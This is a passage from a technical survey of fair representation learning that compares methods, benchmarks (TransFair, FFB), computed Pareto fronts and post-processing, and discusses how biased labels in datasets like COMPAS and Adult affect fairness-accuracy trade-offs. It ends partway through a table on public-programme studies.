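None of these FARE encoders is both useful for a new task and demonstrably safe. The more useful representations have certificates between 0.48 and 0.72, so a firm using them for another purpose might produce a very large gap. The certificate falls to 0.12 only when the representation has lost nearly all its value for the new task.

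Balunović and colleagues report a better result in a smaller test. They trained FNF to predict the Charlson index and lowered the statistical distance to 0.31. Accuracy on MSC2a3 stayed at 73.8%, and on METAB3 it fell from 75.4% to 73.1%. FNF has an advantage here because its invertible encoders keep details that the original task did not need.

### The TransFair benchmark

Pouget and colleagues argue that the usual trade-off curve tests the wrong thing. If researchers train and test an encoder on one label, a representation that keeps much of each record can score the same as a single bit that holds the classifier's answer. The difference matters a great deal in the situations fair representations are meant for, such as when a company's teams want to predict different things from the same customer records.

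Their benchmark, TransFair, therefore adds four new tasks to each of two datasets, Californian census records from 2014 and Heritage Health. They chose tasks by four criteria:

- The dataset is large and has at least one task largely unrelated to the training label.
- An ordinary classifier has a gap between 0.05 and 0.5 on every task, so there is some unfairness to remove, but not an overwhelming amount.
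- The tasks vary in how often their labels agree with the training label.
- An ordinary classifier is 70% to 90% accurate and at least five points better than a constant one.

On the census data, the training label is whether income is above $50,000. The new labels' agreement with it ranges from 86.3% of people for a related question about earnings to 54.5% for weeks worked in the year. On Health, agreement with the Charlson index ranges from 70.3% for METAB3 to 50.0% for MSC2a3. Pouget and colleagues treat 50% agreement as independence, which is exact only if at least one of the two labels splits people evenly. Some of their "uncorrelated" tasks may therefore be slightly related to the training label.

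FARE, sIPM, CVIB, FCRL and FNF, all trained with only the training label, did reasonably well on closely related tasks and much worse on distant ones. FARE looked best on the training labels, but sIPM was as good or slightly better on several other labels, such as commuting time.

On some of the Health tasks, classifiers trained on supposedly fair representations had larger gaps than a classifier trained on the original records. This does not contradict the bound from the statistical distance, which limits only how large the gap can be. On MSC2a3, an ordinary classifier has a gap of only 0.20, well below the limit for the original records, because it can use good medical information. An encoder trained for the Charlson index may discard that information and keep features linked to age, which a classifier then has to rely on.

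One obvious remedy is to train the encoder to preserve the record instead of one label. Pouget and colleagues did this with FARE by rewarding splits that put similar people in the same leaf. Results improved considerably on distant tasks and got worse on close ones. A similar change to sIPM and CVIB helped a little on some tasks and not at all on others. Pouget and colleagues also tried trees with up to 12,800 leaves in the new version of FARE, but above 200 leaves the method generally could not calculate a certificate, so some of the added usefulness came without the guarantee.

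The experiments with FRG had similar results. On Health, MIFR, CVIB and LAFTR broke the fairness limit more often on the new task, predicting whether a patient was over 50, than on predicting the Charlson index. Most of the encoders trained with Charlson labels also gave the least accurate predictions of age.

### The case for testing on one task

Sometimes the data owner knows the task, as a hospital network might when it shares records with one contractor for one purpose. The usual curve then shows accuracy on the task the data will be used for. If the owner also has labels for that task, training the representation on them works better. When Pouget and colleagues trained FARE directly on each new label, it reached a reasonable trade-off on all of them, including those where every transferred representation had done poorly. Researchers still work on this setting, for example in *Task-tailored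 Pre-processing* (2026).

If the task is known, however, there is less reason to use a representation. Cerrato and colleagues point out that adjusting a classifier's decisions after it makes them is provably optimal if the sensitive attribute is available. A single-task curve is most informative when the contractor cannot be trusted to apply such a method, and the owner then needs the worst-case gap as well as the measured one.

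TransFair also covers only a small sample of possible tasks. It uses two datasets, one definition of fairness and one type of downstream network, and a method that does well on its eight new tasks may fail on others. Reporting only the familiar tasks at least lets other researchers compare the results with those from a decade of earlier work.

Equalized odds has to be tested on known tasks because it depends on true labels. *Impossibility results for fair representations* shows that to guarantee any definition that involves true labels, an owner needs those labels as well as the population's data. FARE can certify equalized odds by running its procedure separately on people with positive labels and people with negative labels. Each certificate covers only the task whose labels the owner used, and on Health these certificates were much looser at high accuracy than those for demographic parity.

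## How close the methods come to the best possible curve

A measured trade-off curve may be low because the dataset is hard or because the method is poor. In *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, Mark Kozdoba, Binyamin Perets and Shie Mannor distinguish these causes by computing the best possible curve without training an encoder. Five leading methods for learning fair representations almost never got above it. Other studies compare many methods under one protocol. In one, with 11,000 models, adjusting the decision thresholds of a single accurate classifier matched or beat every other method. But that study measured fairness by equalized odds and included only one representation learner, the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues.

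### Computing the curve without an encoder

An encoder can transform a record in countless ways. Kozdoba and colleagues prove two results that leave only a few of them worth considering.

The *factorisation lemma* says which parts of a record matter. Let $\eta_a(x)$ be the probability that someone in group $a$ with record $x$ has a positive label, and let $E(Z)$ be the lowest error that any classifier can reach from a representation $Z$. For every $Z$ there is another representation $Z'$ that uses only a person's group and label probability, with

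$$E(Z') \le E(Z), \qquad \Delta^*(Z') \le \Delta^*(Z)$$

Two men with the same chance of being high earners can therefore be treated the same, however different their jobs and schooling. We build $Z'$ by pooling all the men with that chance and giving each a code drawn from those the original representation assigned to the pool. The number of men with each code and the share of high earners among them stay the same.

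By the *invertibility theorem*, for every $Z$ there is a $Z'$ with the same statistical distance and no more error, in which people in the same group share a code only if they have the same label probability. If a code covers men with two different label probabilities, in shares $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$, it can be split into two codes, one for each kind of man, with the women assigned to them at random in the same proportions. Each new code has the same ratio of men to women as the old one, so the distance does not change. A firm with the new codes can predict at least as well as before.

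The search is now small enough to solve numerically:

1. Train a classifier (XGBoost) separately on each group, and calibrate it so that about 30% of the people it rates at 30% really have positive labels.
2. Sort each group's label probabilities into bins, and count the share $\beta_a(u)$ of group $a$ in each bin $u$.
3. For each permitted distance $\gamma$, find the least harmful way of merging men's bins with women's bins.

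Each code in step 3 has a label $(u, v, j)$, for a men's bin $u$, a women's bin $v$ and a copy number $j$. The unknowns $r^0_{uvj}$ and $r^1_{uvj}$ are the shares of those two bins that receive the code. The computation minimises

$$\sum_z P(z)\,\min(p_z,\, 1-p_z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{u,v,j}\big|\beta_0(u)\,r^0_{uvj} - \beta_1(v)\,r^1_{uvj}\big| \le \gamma$$

where $p_z$ is the share of positive labels among people with code $z$. The copies are there because the best solution may mix the same two bins in several different proportions. Kozdoba and colleagues prove that the number of copies needed for a given precision does not depend on the dataset, and they used five. With ten bins per group, that makes 500 codes and 1,000 unknowns, whether the data have a thousand records or a million.

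The error is a concave function of the unknowns, so a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Kozdoba and colleagues saw no sign of this, and repeated runs gave almost identical results. That doesn't rule the problem out, because a solver could get stuck at the same solution every time. Their experiments took less than a day in total on a desktop computer.

### An example with two bins

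Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and each person's chance of being a high earner is either 0.9 or 0.2. The chance is 0.9 for 60% of men and 30% of women.

The best ordinary classifier says "yes" to everyone with a chance of 0.9. It is right about 90% of them and about 80% of the rest, which makes 84.5% overall, and its demographic parity gap is 0.30. A perfectly fair encoder needs three codes:

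| Code | Men who get it | Women who get it | High earners | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% (chance 0.9) | 30% (chance 0.9) | 90% | yes |
| 2 | 40% (chance 0.2) | 40% (chance 0.2) | 20% | no |
| 3 | 30% (chance 0.9) | 30% (chance 0.2) | 55% | yes |

Only code 3 lowers accuracy. It covers 30% of the population, and a classifier labels 55% of these people correctly, compared with 85% if it could tell them apart. Overall accuracy falls by 0.30 × 30 = 9 points, to 75.5%.

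If the owner permits a distance of $\gamma$, a share $\gamma$ of each sex can leave code 3, the men for code 1 and the women for code 2. The best accuracy for any $\gamma$ up to 0.30 is then

$$0.755 + 0.3\,\gamma$$

so it is 78.5% at a distance of 0.10 and 81.5% at 0.20. The line is straight because everyone in code 3 adds the same expected error. Real data contain many different label probabilities, and the best encoder merges the closest calls first, so real curves bend.

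The base rates in this example are 62% and 41%. If they were the only constraint, accuracy could reach 89.5% with no gap, but label noise lowers the highest achievable accuracy by 14 points.

### One known task needs only one bit

A firm that wants accurate predictions will answer "yes" to both code 1 and code 3, so the owner could merge the two codes and release a single bit without losing accuracy or creating a gap. Kozdoba and colleagues prove that this merging always works. The best curve for representations is therefore the same as the best curve for classifiers when performance is measured by accuracy and fairness by demographic parity.

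The proof combines two facts. A classifier's prediction can serve as the whole representation, as noted earlier, and the statistical distance bounds the gap of every downstream classifier.

For a single known task, protecting people against a hostile firm need not reduce accuracy. A learned encoder also cannot beat the best fair classifier that has the same information. If it does worse, the cause is its training or some restriction on it. A common restriction is that the trained encoder does not use each person's group, as in the method of Moyer and colleagues. The computed curve assumes that the encoder does use it, so part of such a method's shortfall may come from this difference.

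The equivalence fails for other measures of performance. Suppose a firm wants good probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and measures the uncertainty about the label that remains once it knows the code. In the example, that uncertainty is 0.61 bits with no fairness requirement, 0.73 bits with the three fair codes and 0.80 bits with the single bit. The method of Kozdoba and colleagues can compute a best curve for this measure too, but it allows only two groups. The method of Xian, Yin and Zhao allows any number of groups but applies only to accuracy.

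The factorisation lemma also depends on the label, because two people who are equally likely to have a high income may have very different chances of illness. A curve computed for one label therefore does not help an owner who does not know which label will be predicted.

### Five representation methods against the computed curve

Kozdoba and colleagues compared their curve with five methods (CVIB, FCRL, FNF, sIPM and FARE), each run with many settings, on Heritage Health and on the California and whole-US versions of ACSIncome. Their curve was at least as high as the best of the five at almost every operating point. The results appear only as plots, so each method's shortfall is hard to quantify.

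A point above the computed curve means that the curve is slightly wrong, unless the point is there because of sampling noise. The curve could be wrong for a few reasons.

Coarse bins make the curve too low. With one bin per group in the example above, the computation would use only the base rates of 62% and 41%, and the highest accuracy it could find would be 60.5% instead of 84.5%. A solver stuck at a local solution would also make the curve too low. Overconfident probabilities make it too high. If the classifier gave probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, the computed curve would run from 80.3% to 92.3% accuracy, while the true one runs from 75.5% to 84.5%.

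Calibration deals with overconfidence, but it cannot restore information that XGBoost missed. A curve based on well-calibrated but imperfect scores is the best possible only for those scores, so a network that predicts the label a little better than XGBoost could land above it. I would therefore treat the curve as a demanding benchmark that is probably close to the true best curve, not a hard limit.

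*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* handles this uncertainty more explicitly. It trains one network to cover the whole range of fairness weights, then uses a separate tenth of the data to compute 95% confidence intervals for the best achievable accuracy at each fairness gap. The curves differ a lot between datasets, so the paper argues against imposing the same fairness threshold everywhere.

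The evidence is mixed on how much classifiers could still improve. Kozdoba and colleagues tested two popular methods on Adult, COMPAS and a law school dataset. FairGBM adds fairness constraints to boosted decision trees, and the other method adjusts each group's threshold after training. Both were considerably less accurate than the computed curve shows is possible at the same gap. Neither method ever produced a gap above 0.2, which Kozdoba and colleagues also criticise. This objection is weak for Adult and COMPAS, where ordinary classifiers also have gaps below 0.2.

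Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used a different algorithm, FairFront, to compute an upper bound on the best curve, and found that leading fairness methods came close to it on standard tabular data. A survey had already counted nearly 400 methods, and they see diminishing returns in testing more on Adult and COMPAS. The methods did much worse when one group had more missing values than the other. A better algorithm cannot supply the missing values, so Wang and colleagues favour collecting data instead.

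The two papers may disagree partly because they used different versions of the data. According to Kozdoba and colleagues, FairFront's implementation needs a few hand-picked features sorted into bins, because it finds label probabilities by counting. Ordinary methods should get close to the limit more easily on such simplified data.

### Estimating the limits with a trained network

Images have no obvious columns to put in bins. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, estimate the limits by training a network, and they distinguish two curves:

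- The *data-space trade-off* is the best that anyone can do with the available features.
- The *label-space trade-off* is the best that someone could do who knew every person's label and group.

In the two-bin example, the data-space curve is at 75.5% when the gap is zero, and the label-space curve is at 89.5%. A model can fall between the two curves only with better features or more data, and no model can lie above the label-space curve.

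Their method, U-FaTE, looks for a representation $Z$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{Dep}(Z, Y) - \lambda\,\text{Dep}(Z, A)$$

where Dep is a measure of statistical dependence that also captures non-linear relationships. For equalized odds, the second term compares only people with the same label. Training alternates between two steps. Gradient descent improves a network that extracts features from the image, and an exact formula then gives the best final layer for those features. Repeating this for many values of $\lambda$ traces a curve.

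The task on FairFace, a set of face photographs, was to predict sex, with race as the sensitive attribute. Three existing methods for learning fair representations reached accuracies of 91.4% to 93.3%, with demographic parity gaps of about 0.06. U-FaTE's data-space estimate had 94.4% accuracy and a gap of 0.03. Fairness and accuracy hardly conflicted on this task, and the three methods fell short of the estimate on both.

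Dehdashtian and colleagues then placed more than 1,000 published image models on the same plots. Over 900 were trained on labelled images, and over 100 were "zero-shot" models, which classify a picture by matching it with a written description. Most were far from the estimated limits. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise high cheekbones, the best models trained on labelled images reached the data-space curve, but only where the demographic parity gap was above 0.20.

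This result shows that good general-purpose image features are not automatically fair. It is not much evidence about fairness methods, because most of these models were not trained to be fair.

The estimated curve may also be too low or too high. It could be too low because U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the optimum, and Dehdashtian and colleagues say their estimates are probably suboptimal. It could be too high because they fitted and scored U-FaTE on all the images, with no separate test set. A few models on FairFace beat the data-space estimate. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this to the models' much larger training sets, which is plausible, but an estimate that was too low would produce the same result.

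### When the prediction is a number

For regression, where the prediction is a number such as a salary, the best curve has a simple geometric description. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) measures error by squared loss and unfairness by the average Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions. This distance is roughly how far one group's predictions would have to move to match another's.

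The best perfectly fair predictor provably moves every group's predictions to a common "average" distribution, the *Wasserstein barycentre*. The best partly fair predictors stop part way there. Suppose the best predictions for men and women have the same spread but average $40,000 and $30,000, and the groups are the same size. Perfect fairness lowers each man's prediction by $5,000 and raises each woman's by $5,000. Moving the predictions half as far halves the gap between the groups but adds only a quarter as much squared error. The first reductions in unfairness therefore add little error even when everyone is equally hard to predict, unlike in the two-bin example.

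Xu and Strohmer approximate this result by transforming the data before training, with a linear map and a shift for each group. The data's owner has to do this only once, but would have to adjust predictions separately for every new model.

### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Computed limits show how much methods could still improve, but most researchers choose a method by comparing it with others, and published results are a poor guide for that comparison. *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark; Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024) lists five papers whose reported accuracies on the Adult dataset range from about 68% to 85%. Two of these accuracies are below the 75.4% that a constant classifier gets.

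The benchmark removes many of these differences by giving every method the same preprocessing, network type and training schedule. It covers 14 tabular and image datasets, plus a test on online comments. Han, Chi and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments, which took 14,428 hours of GPU time. They tested only methods that act during training: penalties on the gap itself, two penalties on the dependence between predictions and the group, and two adversarial methods. One of the adversarial methods, LAFTR, is the only representation learner in the benchmark, and they treat it as a way to train one classifier.

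HSIC, a penalty on statistical dependence that had not been a popular baseline, gave the best overall trade-off on tabular data but did less well on images. Ordinary adversarial training was erratic, and raising its fairness weight did not reliably make it fairer. LAFTR had the steadiest fairness scores during training, which is surprising because Kim and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both had trouble with it. The benchmark trains its adversarial methods with gradient reversal instead of alternating updates. This may have helped LAFTR, although ordinary adversarial training was still erratic with it.

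Han, Chi and colleagues also trained an ordinary network ten times on each dataset, with different data splits and random seeds. The table gives the average demographic parity gap and its standard deviation. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows roughly how far apart two methods' five-run averages must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation, if the methods vary as much as the ordinary network does.

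| Dataset and attribute | Gap | Standard deviation | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS income, sex | 0.091 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Adult, sex | 0.167 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| CelebA (attractiveness), sex | 0.524 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.168 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Bank marketing, age | 0.109 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| German credit, age | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.075 |

The German credit data have only 1,000 records, so a method would have to remove more than half of the gap to be distinguishable from noise. Small differences between methods on COMPAS also mean little. The two census datasets are much better for ranking methods.

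Some datasets have almost no gap to remove. On the census questions about employment, public health insurance and moving house, the ordinary network's gap for sex and race was at most 0.021, and Han, Chi and colleagues advise against using these questions for fairness tests. The same three questions make up 72 of the 120 census tasks on which Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM, though a third of those tasks use age, which can have larger gaps. Averages over all 120 tasks may therefore understate a method's effect where the gap is substantial.

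### Adjusting a finished classifier

The benchmark leaves out the simplest approach, *post-processing*, which means training the most accurate classifier possible and then setting a different decision threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing because they often required it to equalise error rates exactly but did not require this of other methods, and because they compared methods that used underlying models of different quality.

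They solve the second problem by *unprocessing*, which means taking a model trained to be fair and choosing new thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy alone. The result shows how good the model's underlying scores are, so researchers can compare the model with ordinary ones on equal terms.

The study used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each, and a medical survey. Some tasks appeared in more than one version, for a total of 11 scenarios. In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt did the following:

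1. Train 1,000 models: 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 random settings each.
2. Unprocess all of them, and pick the one with the highest accuracy on validation data.
3. For each permitted equalized odds gap, in steps of 0.01, find the thresholds that give this one model the highest accuracy.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

They define the equalized odds gap as the larger of the two differences in rates, not their sum or average. In the four-code example, the gap is 0.13.

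In every scenario, the single adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The ACSIncome test set has about 330,000 people, so the margin of error for accuracy is only about 0.13 points, and models that matched there were very close. These intervals account for the choice of test records but not for variation between training runs. Still, each scenario included 1,000 competing models, so it is unlikely that a bad random seed hid a clearly better method.

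The winning model on two of the five census tasks was a plain gradient-boosting model (an ensemble of decision trees). On the other three, the winner came from a fairness method, and unprocessing had then removed its fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods produce better scores because they use more computing power. One of the strongest, exponentiated gradient, took about ten times as long to train as the plain model.

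The factorisation lemma helps to explain the result. If only a person's group and label probability matter, a model that estimates label probabilities well already provides everything needed for a fair classifier except the thresholds. Cruz and Hardt cite an older theorem that gives the same result for equalized odds. Gradient boosting probably comes close to the true probabilities on large census tables, but it may not on images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test.

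Learned representations did badly in this study. The 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues reached small gaps only with a steep loss of accuracy, and none of its models combined high accuracy with small gaps, as models from the other methods did. This is strong evidence against that method but weak evidence against later ones, since the study did not include LAFTR, FCRL, FNF or FARE. The study also measured equalized odds, while most of those later methods aim at demographic parity.

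Post-processing also requires knowing each person's group and having permission to use it. It still depends on the firms' cooperation unless the owner applies the thresholds and releases only the answers.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In most later comparisons, post-processing is hard to beat, though some textbook-style accounts still contradict this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that methods acting during training typically achieve the best trade-off because they optimise accuracy and fairness at the same time. Cruz and Hardt's results on large tabular datasets are evidence against this claim. It is more plausible when the classifier cannot use group membership, because separate thresholds cannot then be set for each group.

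*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested the three kinds of method on synthetic records, generated to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Post-processing corrected the most bias for a given level of performance, and was more reliable than changing the data or the training. The most consistent post-processing method was reject option classification, which changes only decisions about people close to the threshold. A method designed to keep the scores calibrated while equalising error rates was much less predictable.

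Combining methods does not seem to help much. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports experiments on ACSIncome and ENEM, a dataset of Brazilian school exam results. The researchers trained a model with a fairness penalty until its gap fell below a set level, then switched to post-processing. The results were usually between those of the two methods used alone.

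Rankings also depend on the measure. In *FairRF*'s comparison, reweighting the training records and fitting a logistic regression worked best for demographic parity. Post-processing a random forest worked best for a measure that averages differences in error rates, and no method was clearly best for equal true positive rates. FairRF did best when the comparison combined accuracy with a correlation score based on true and false positives and negatives, but the researchers were testing their own method.

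Methods that change the data before training, which include fair representations, have had less of this kind of testing. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) notes that they lack standard evaluation tools and offers one, FairPrep, for tabular data. A useful next experiment would compare FARE, FNF and FCRL against a well-tuned gradient-boosting model with adjusted thresholds, on the same large census tasks and using demographic parity as the measure. The equivalence lemma makes this a fair comparison for a single task, and the computed curve would show how much each method could still improve.

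## Whether the benchmark results carry over to real decisions

Most of the trade-off curves discussed so far come from a few public datasets, and real decisions may differ from these in ways that change the result. On census data, the accuracy lost to fairness depends on the income threshold and the state people live in. In other datasets, the labels may be biased, so fairness can lower accuracy against the recorded labels while raising it against the correct ones. Two large studies of public programmes found little or no conflict between fairness and accuracy, but neither aimed for demographic parity or used a learned representation.

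### The $50,000 threshold

The Adult dataset labels people by whether they earn more than $50,000, about twice the median US income of $26,000 in 1994. Ding and colleagues found that this threshold was at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Almost all the women and Black people in the data therefore have the same label, which makes them easy to classify. A logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, but 92.7% on women and 91.4% on Black people, whereas models more often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

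To try other thresholds, Ding and colleagues rebuilt Adult from its original source, with exact incomes for 49,531 people. They varied the income threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000 and applied three fairness methods at each one: Zemel and colleagues' 2013 representation method, exponentiated gradient and post-processing. Achieving demographic parity lowered accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000, the threshold used in Adult, the field's default dataset.

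A simple model shows why the threshold matters. Suppose women's incomes follow the same bell curve as men's, shifted down by half a standard deviation. At a threshold midway between the two averages, the base rates differ by 20 percentage points. At a threshold that only 10% of men exceed, they differ by 6 points, because few people of either sex earn more than that.

Factors other than the income threshold also affect how much accuracy is lost when a model is made fairer. By 2018, 37% of the people in ACSIncome earned more than $50,000, which should make the loss larger there than on Adult. Yet Liu and colleagues' penalty reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points on census income data with sex as the attribute.

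### Other places, years and groups

Ding and colleagues also compared US states, using the newer data and the gap between white and Black people. Post-processing for demographic parity lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. The method of Zemel and colleagues reduced the gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Results also depended on whether they trained one classifier for the whole country or one per state:

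| Method | Accuracy, national | Gap, national | Accuracy, state by state | Gap, state by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 81.7% | 0.177 | 82.8% | 0.169 |
| Zemel and colleagues | 78.7% | 0.166 | 79.4% | 0.140 |
| Post-processing | 79.2% | 0.003 | 80.2% | 0.006 |

The representation method lost about as much accuracy as post-processing and left most of the gap in place.

A classifier that satisfied demographic parity in one state often violated it in another. But when Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on 2014 data and tested them on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly and the gaps between groups hardly changed, with or without a fairness method. A data owner who certifies an encoder on one state's records therefore has more reason to worry about users in other states than about users a few years later.

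Real populations also contain more than two groups. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) measured the largest difference between any group's average predicted score and the overall average, as a share of the overall average. The task was to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. For an ordinary network, the difference was 0.046 with two groups, 0.17 when they checked several attributes one at a time, and 0.48 when they checked every combination of attributes. A model's average scores can therefore differ little between two groups but be very far from the overall average for a combination such as older women of one race.

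### What the crime labels record

The Adult label records what it is meant to measure fairly directly. The labels in COMPAS and Communities and Crime are less direct because they depend on what the police did.

ProPublica, the news organisation that assembled the COMPAS data in 2016, counted a defendant as reoffending if county records showed a new arrest within two years. The label is therefore wrong for someone who committed a crime and was never caught, and for an innocent person whom the police arrested. The Communities and Crime label comes from the murders, rapes, robberies and assaults that police departments reported to the FBI for 1995, so it understates violent crime in communities where victims distrust the police or officers record fewer complaints.

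Accuracy on COMPAS measures how well a classifier predicts arrests. If a fairness method lowers it from 65% to 64%, the classifier has become slightly worse at predicting whom the police will arrest. It may have become better or worse at predicting who will commit a crime, but the data cannot show which.

The base rates are open to the same doubt. In COMPAS they are 40.0% for one racial group and 52.9% for the other. If 60% of each group had reoffended, and the police had caught 67% of the reoffenders in the first group and 88% in the second, the records would show about the same rates.

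The calculation that gives a fair classifier's minimum error also gives the minimum share of labels that must be wrong if the groups' true base rates are equal. That share is about 6% on COMPAS and 23% on Crime. Uneven policing could plausibly bias enough labels to explain the whole gap in base rates on COMPAS, but so many communities would have to be mislabeled on Crime that at least part of its gap is probably real.

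### How a trade-off can disappear

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) criticise researchers who assume that labels are biased when they design a fair model but treat the same labels as the truth when they evaluate it.

Suppose a firm wants to predict who will do well in a job. Its records cover 100 men and 100 women who had the same range of test results and actually do the job equally well. Managers rate the men correctly but give bad ratings to a quarter of the women who do well.

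| Test result | People of each sex | Do well, each sex | Men with good ratings | Women with good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 36 | 36 | 27 |
| Middle | 40 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Low | 20 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A classifier given each person's sex and trained to predict the ratings accepts men with high or middle results. Among women, it accepts only those with high results, because fewer than half of the women with middle results have good ratings. The most accurate way to equalise the acceptance rates is to accept women with middle results too.

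| Classifier | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy against ratings | Accuracy against true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 71% | 72% |
| Fair | 0 | 69% | 76% |

The fair classifier is actually four points more accurate, but a trade-off curve drawn from the firm's records would show a two-point loss in accuracy.

Wick and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data in which the two groups had equal base rates. They corrupted the labels by increasing amounts, trained several models on the corrupted labels and scored them on clean ones. Fairer models also predicted the clean labels better. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes and explains the experiment.

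Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, make a related argument in which the labels are correct but the features are flawed. They measure fairness by *equal opportunity*, which requires that people with positive labels have the same chance of a positive answer in both groups. In their example, an exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well in the disadvantaged group. Qualified people average 4 points in both groups, while unqualified people average 1 point in the disadvantaged group and 0 in the other. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average, and half of each group is qualified.

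The most accurate pass marks are 2.5 for the disadvantaged group and 2 for the other group. At these marks, the exam wrongly fails 6.7% of qualified people in the disadvantaged group and 2.3% in the other. Lowering the disadvantaged group's mark to 2 makes these rates equal, but more unqualified people pass, and the group's overall error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%. If the exam worked equally well for everyone, a pass mark of 2 would be both fair and the most accurate choice, with an error of 2.3%. Dutta and colleagues prove that such an ideal version of the data always exists in their setting.

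An examiner cannot immediately use that result, because they have only the actual scores. But Dutta and colleagues also show that collecting a new feature makes the qualified and unqualified people in a group easier to separate exactly when the feature adds information about the label that the existing features lack. In their example, adding a second, weaker exam would reduce the disadvantaged group's lowest possible error from 6.7% to 5.7%.

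### Why correct labels are hard to find

The firm in the example could not tell from its records that its fair classifier was the better one. The records would be identical if the managers had rated everyone correctly and the women really had done less well. In that case, the fair classifier's measured two-point loss in accuracy would be real.

Dutta and colleagues' theorem does not resolve this, because it guarantees that an ideal dataset exists whether or not the world resembles it. They also note that many ideal datasets can fit the same observations. Favier and colleagues similarly conclude that many patterns of label bias could have produced the same data, and that choosing among them takes outside knowledge.

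However, data can sometimes rule out an explanation. Favier and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. In their invented dataset of 63 men and 37 women, every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. This pattern leaves no room for random errors in the men's labels, so the men's true base rate is 45 in 63, or 71%. Among women with doctorates, two thirds have positive labels, so at most a third of the women's true positives can have been wrongly labelled negative. The women's true base rate is therefore at most 15 in 37, or 41%, which means biased labels cannot account for the whole difference in base rates.

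The type of bias matters too. Suppose the managers rate everybody correctly, but half of the women who do well are missing from the firm's records. The classifier that is best for the full population accepts everyone with a high or middle result. In the incomplete records, that means 80% of men and 73.5% of women, so the right classifier appears unfair. Closing the gap would require accepting women with low results or rejecting men with middle ones, and either change would make the classifier less accurate for the full population.

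Favier and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which explains another finding from Wick and colleagues' experiment. When people were missing from the data in a biased way, the fairness methods stopped working, except for one that measured its gap on a separate, unbiased sample without labels. In Favier and colleagues' simulations, an adversarial method performed best with biased labels but poorly with biased selection. The representation method of Zemel and colleagues predicted poorly under both.

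Correct labels are often unavailable. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) points out that the true outcome may be impossible to measure, so people use a substitute such as semester grades. It also notes that outcomes are often known only for people who received a favourable decision. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

Sometimes a better label exists. Favier and colleagues cite a widely used US healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Using a direct measure of health as the label would reduce that bias.

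In other cases, the recorded difference is real. Defrance and colleagues treat the census labels as free of label bias, and on that view the women in the data did earn less than the men. A classifier whose predictions leave out this difference predicts income less accurately, however unjust the reasons for the difference. The argument about biased labels applies to income only if a firm uses income as a proxy for something else, such as ability.

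### A dataset with two sets of labels

Defrance and colleagues tested the argument on data from 856 real school students, labelled with both volunteers' guesses about how well each student would do and the students' actual results. The researchers trained models on the guesses, as a firm with biased labels would have to, and then scored the models against both sets of labels.

Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when scored against the actual results. Methods with better trade-offs on the biased labels did worse on the less biased ones, so the ranking of methods changed too. If that holds more widely, an organisation that relies on the standard curve could choose the wrong method whenever its labels are biased.

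The evidence is still limited. With a test set of 200 students, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and averaging over five random splits of the same students removes only part of that error. The students' actual results may also be biased, as Defrance and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also covers an extreme case, because a human guess about a student is a much weaker label than an arrest record or a tax return. It is mainly useful for showing that the reversal can happen outside synthetic data.

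### Four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four models for programmes that can help only a limited number of people. They developed three with government agencies and the fourth from public data.

| Programme | Whom or what the model looks for | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
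| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people likely to return to jail within a year | white, Black and Hispanic people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | buildings likely to have serious safety violations | richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School support, El Salvador | 10,000 students likely to drop out | students much older than their classmates, and others |
| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | 1,000 projects likely to miss their funding goal | schools with more and fewer poor pupils |

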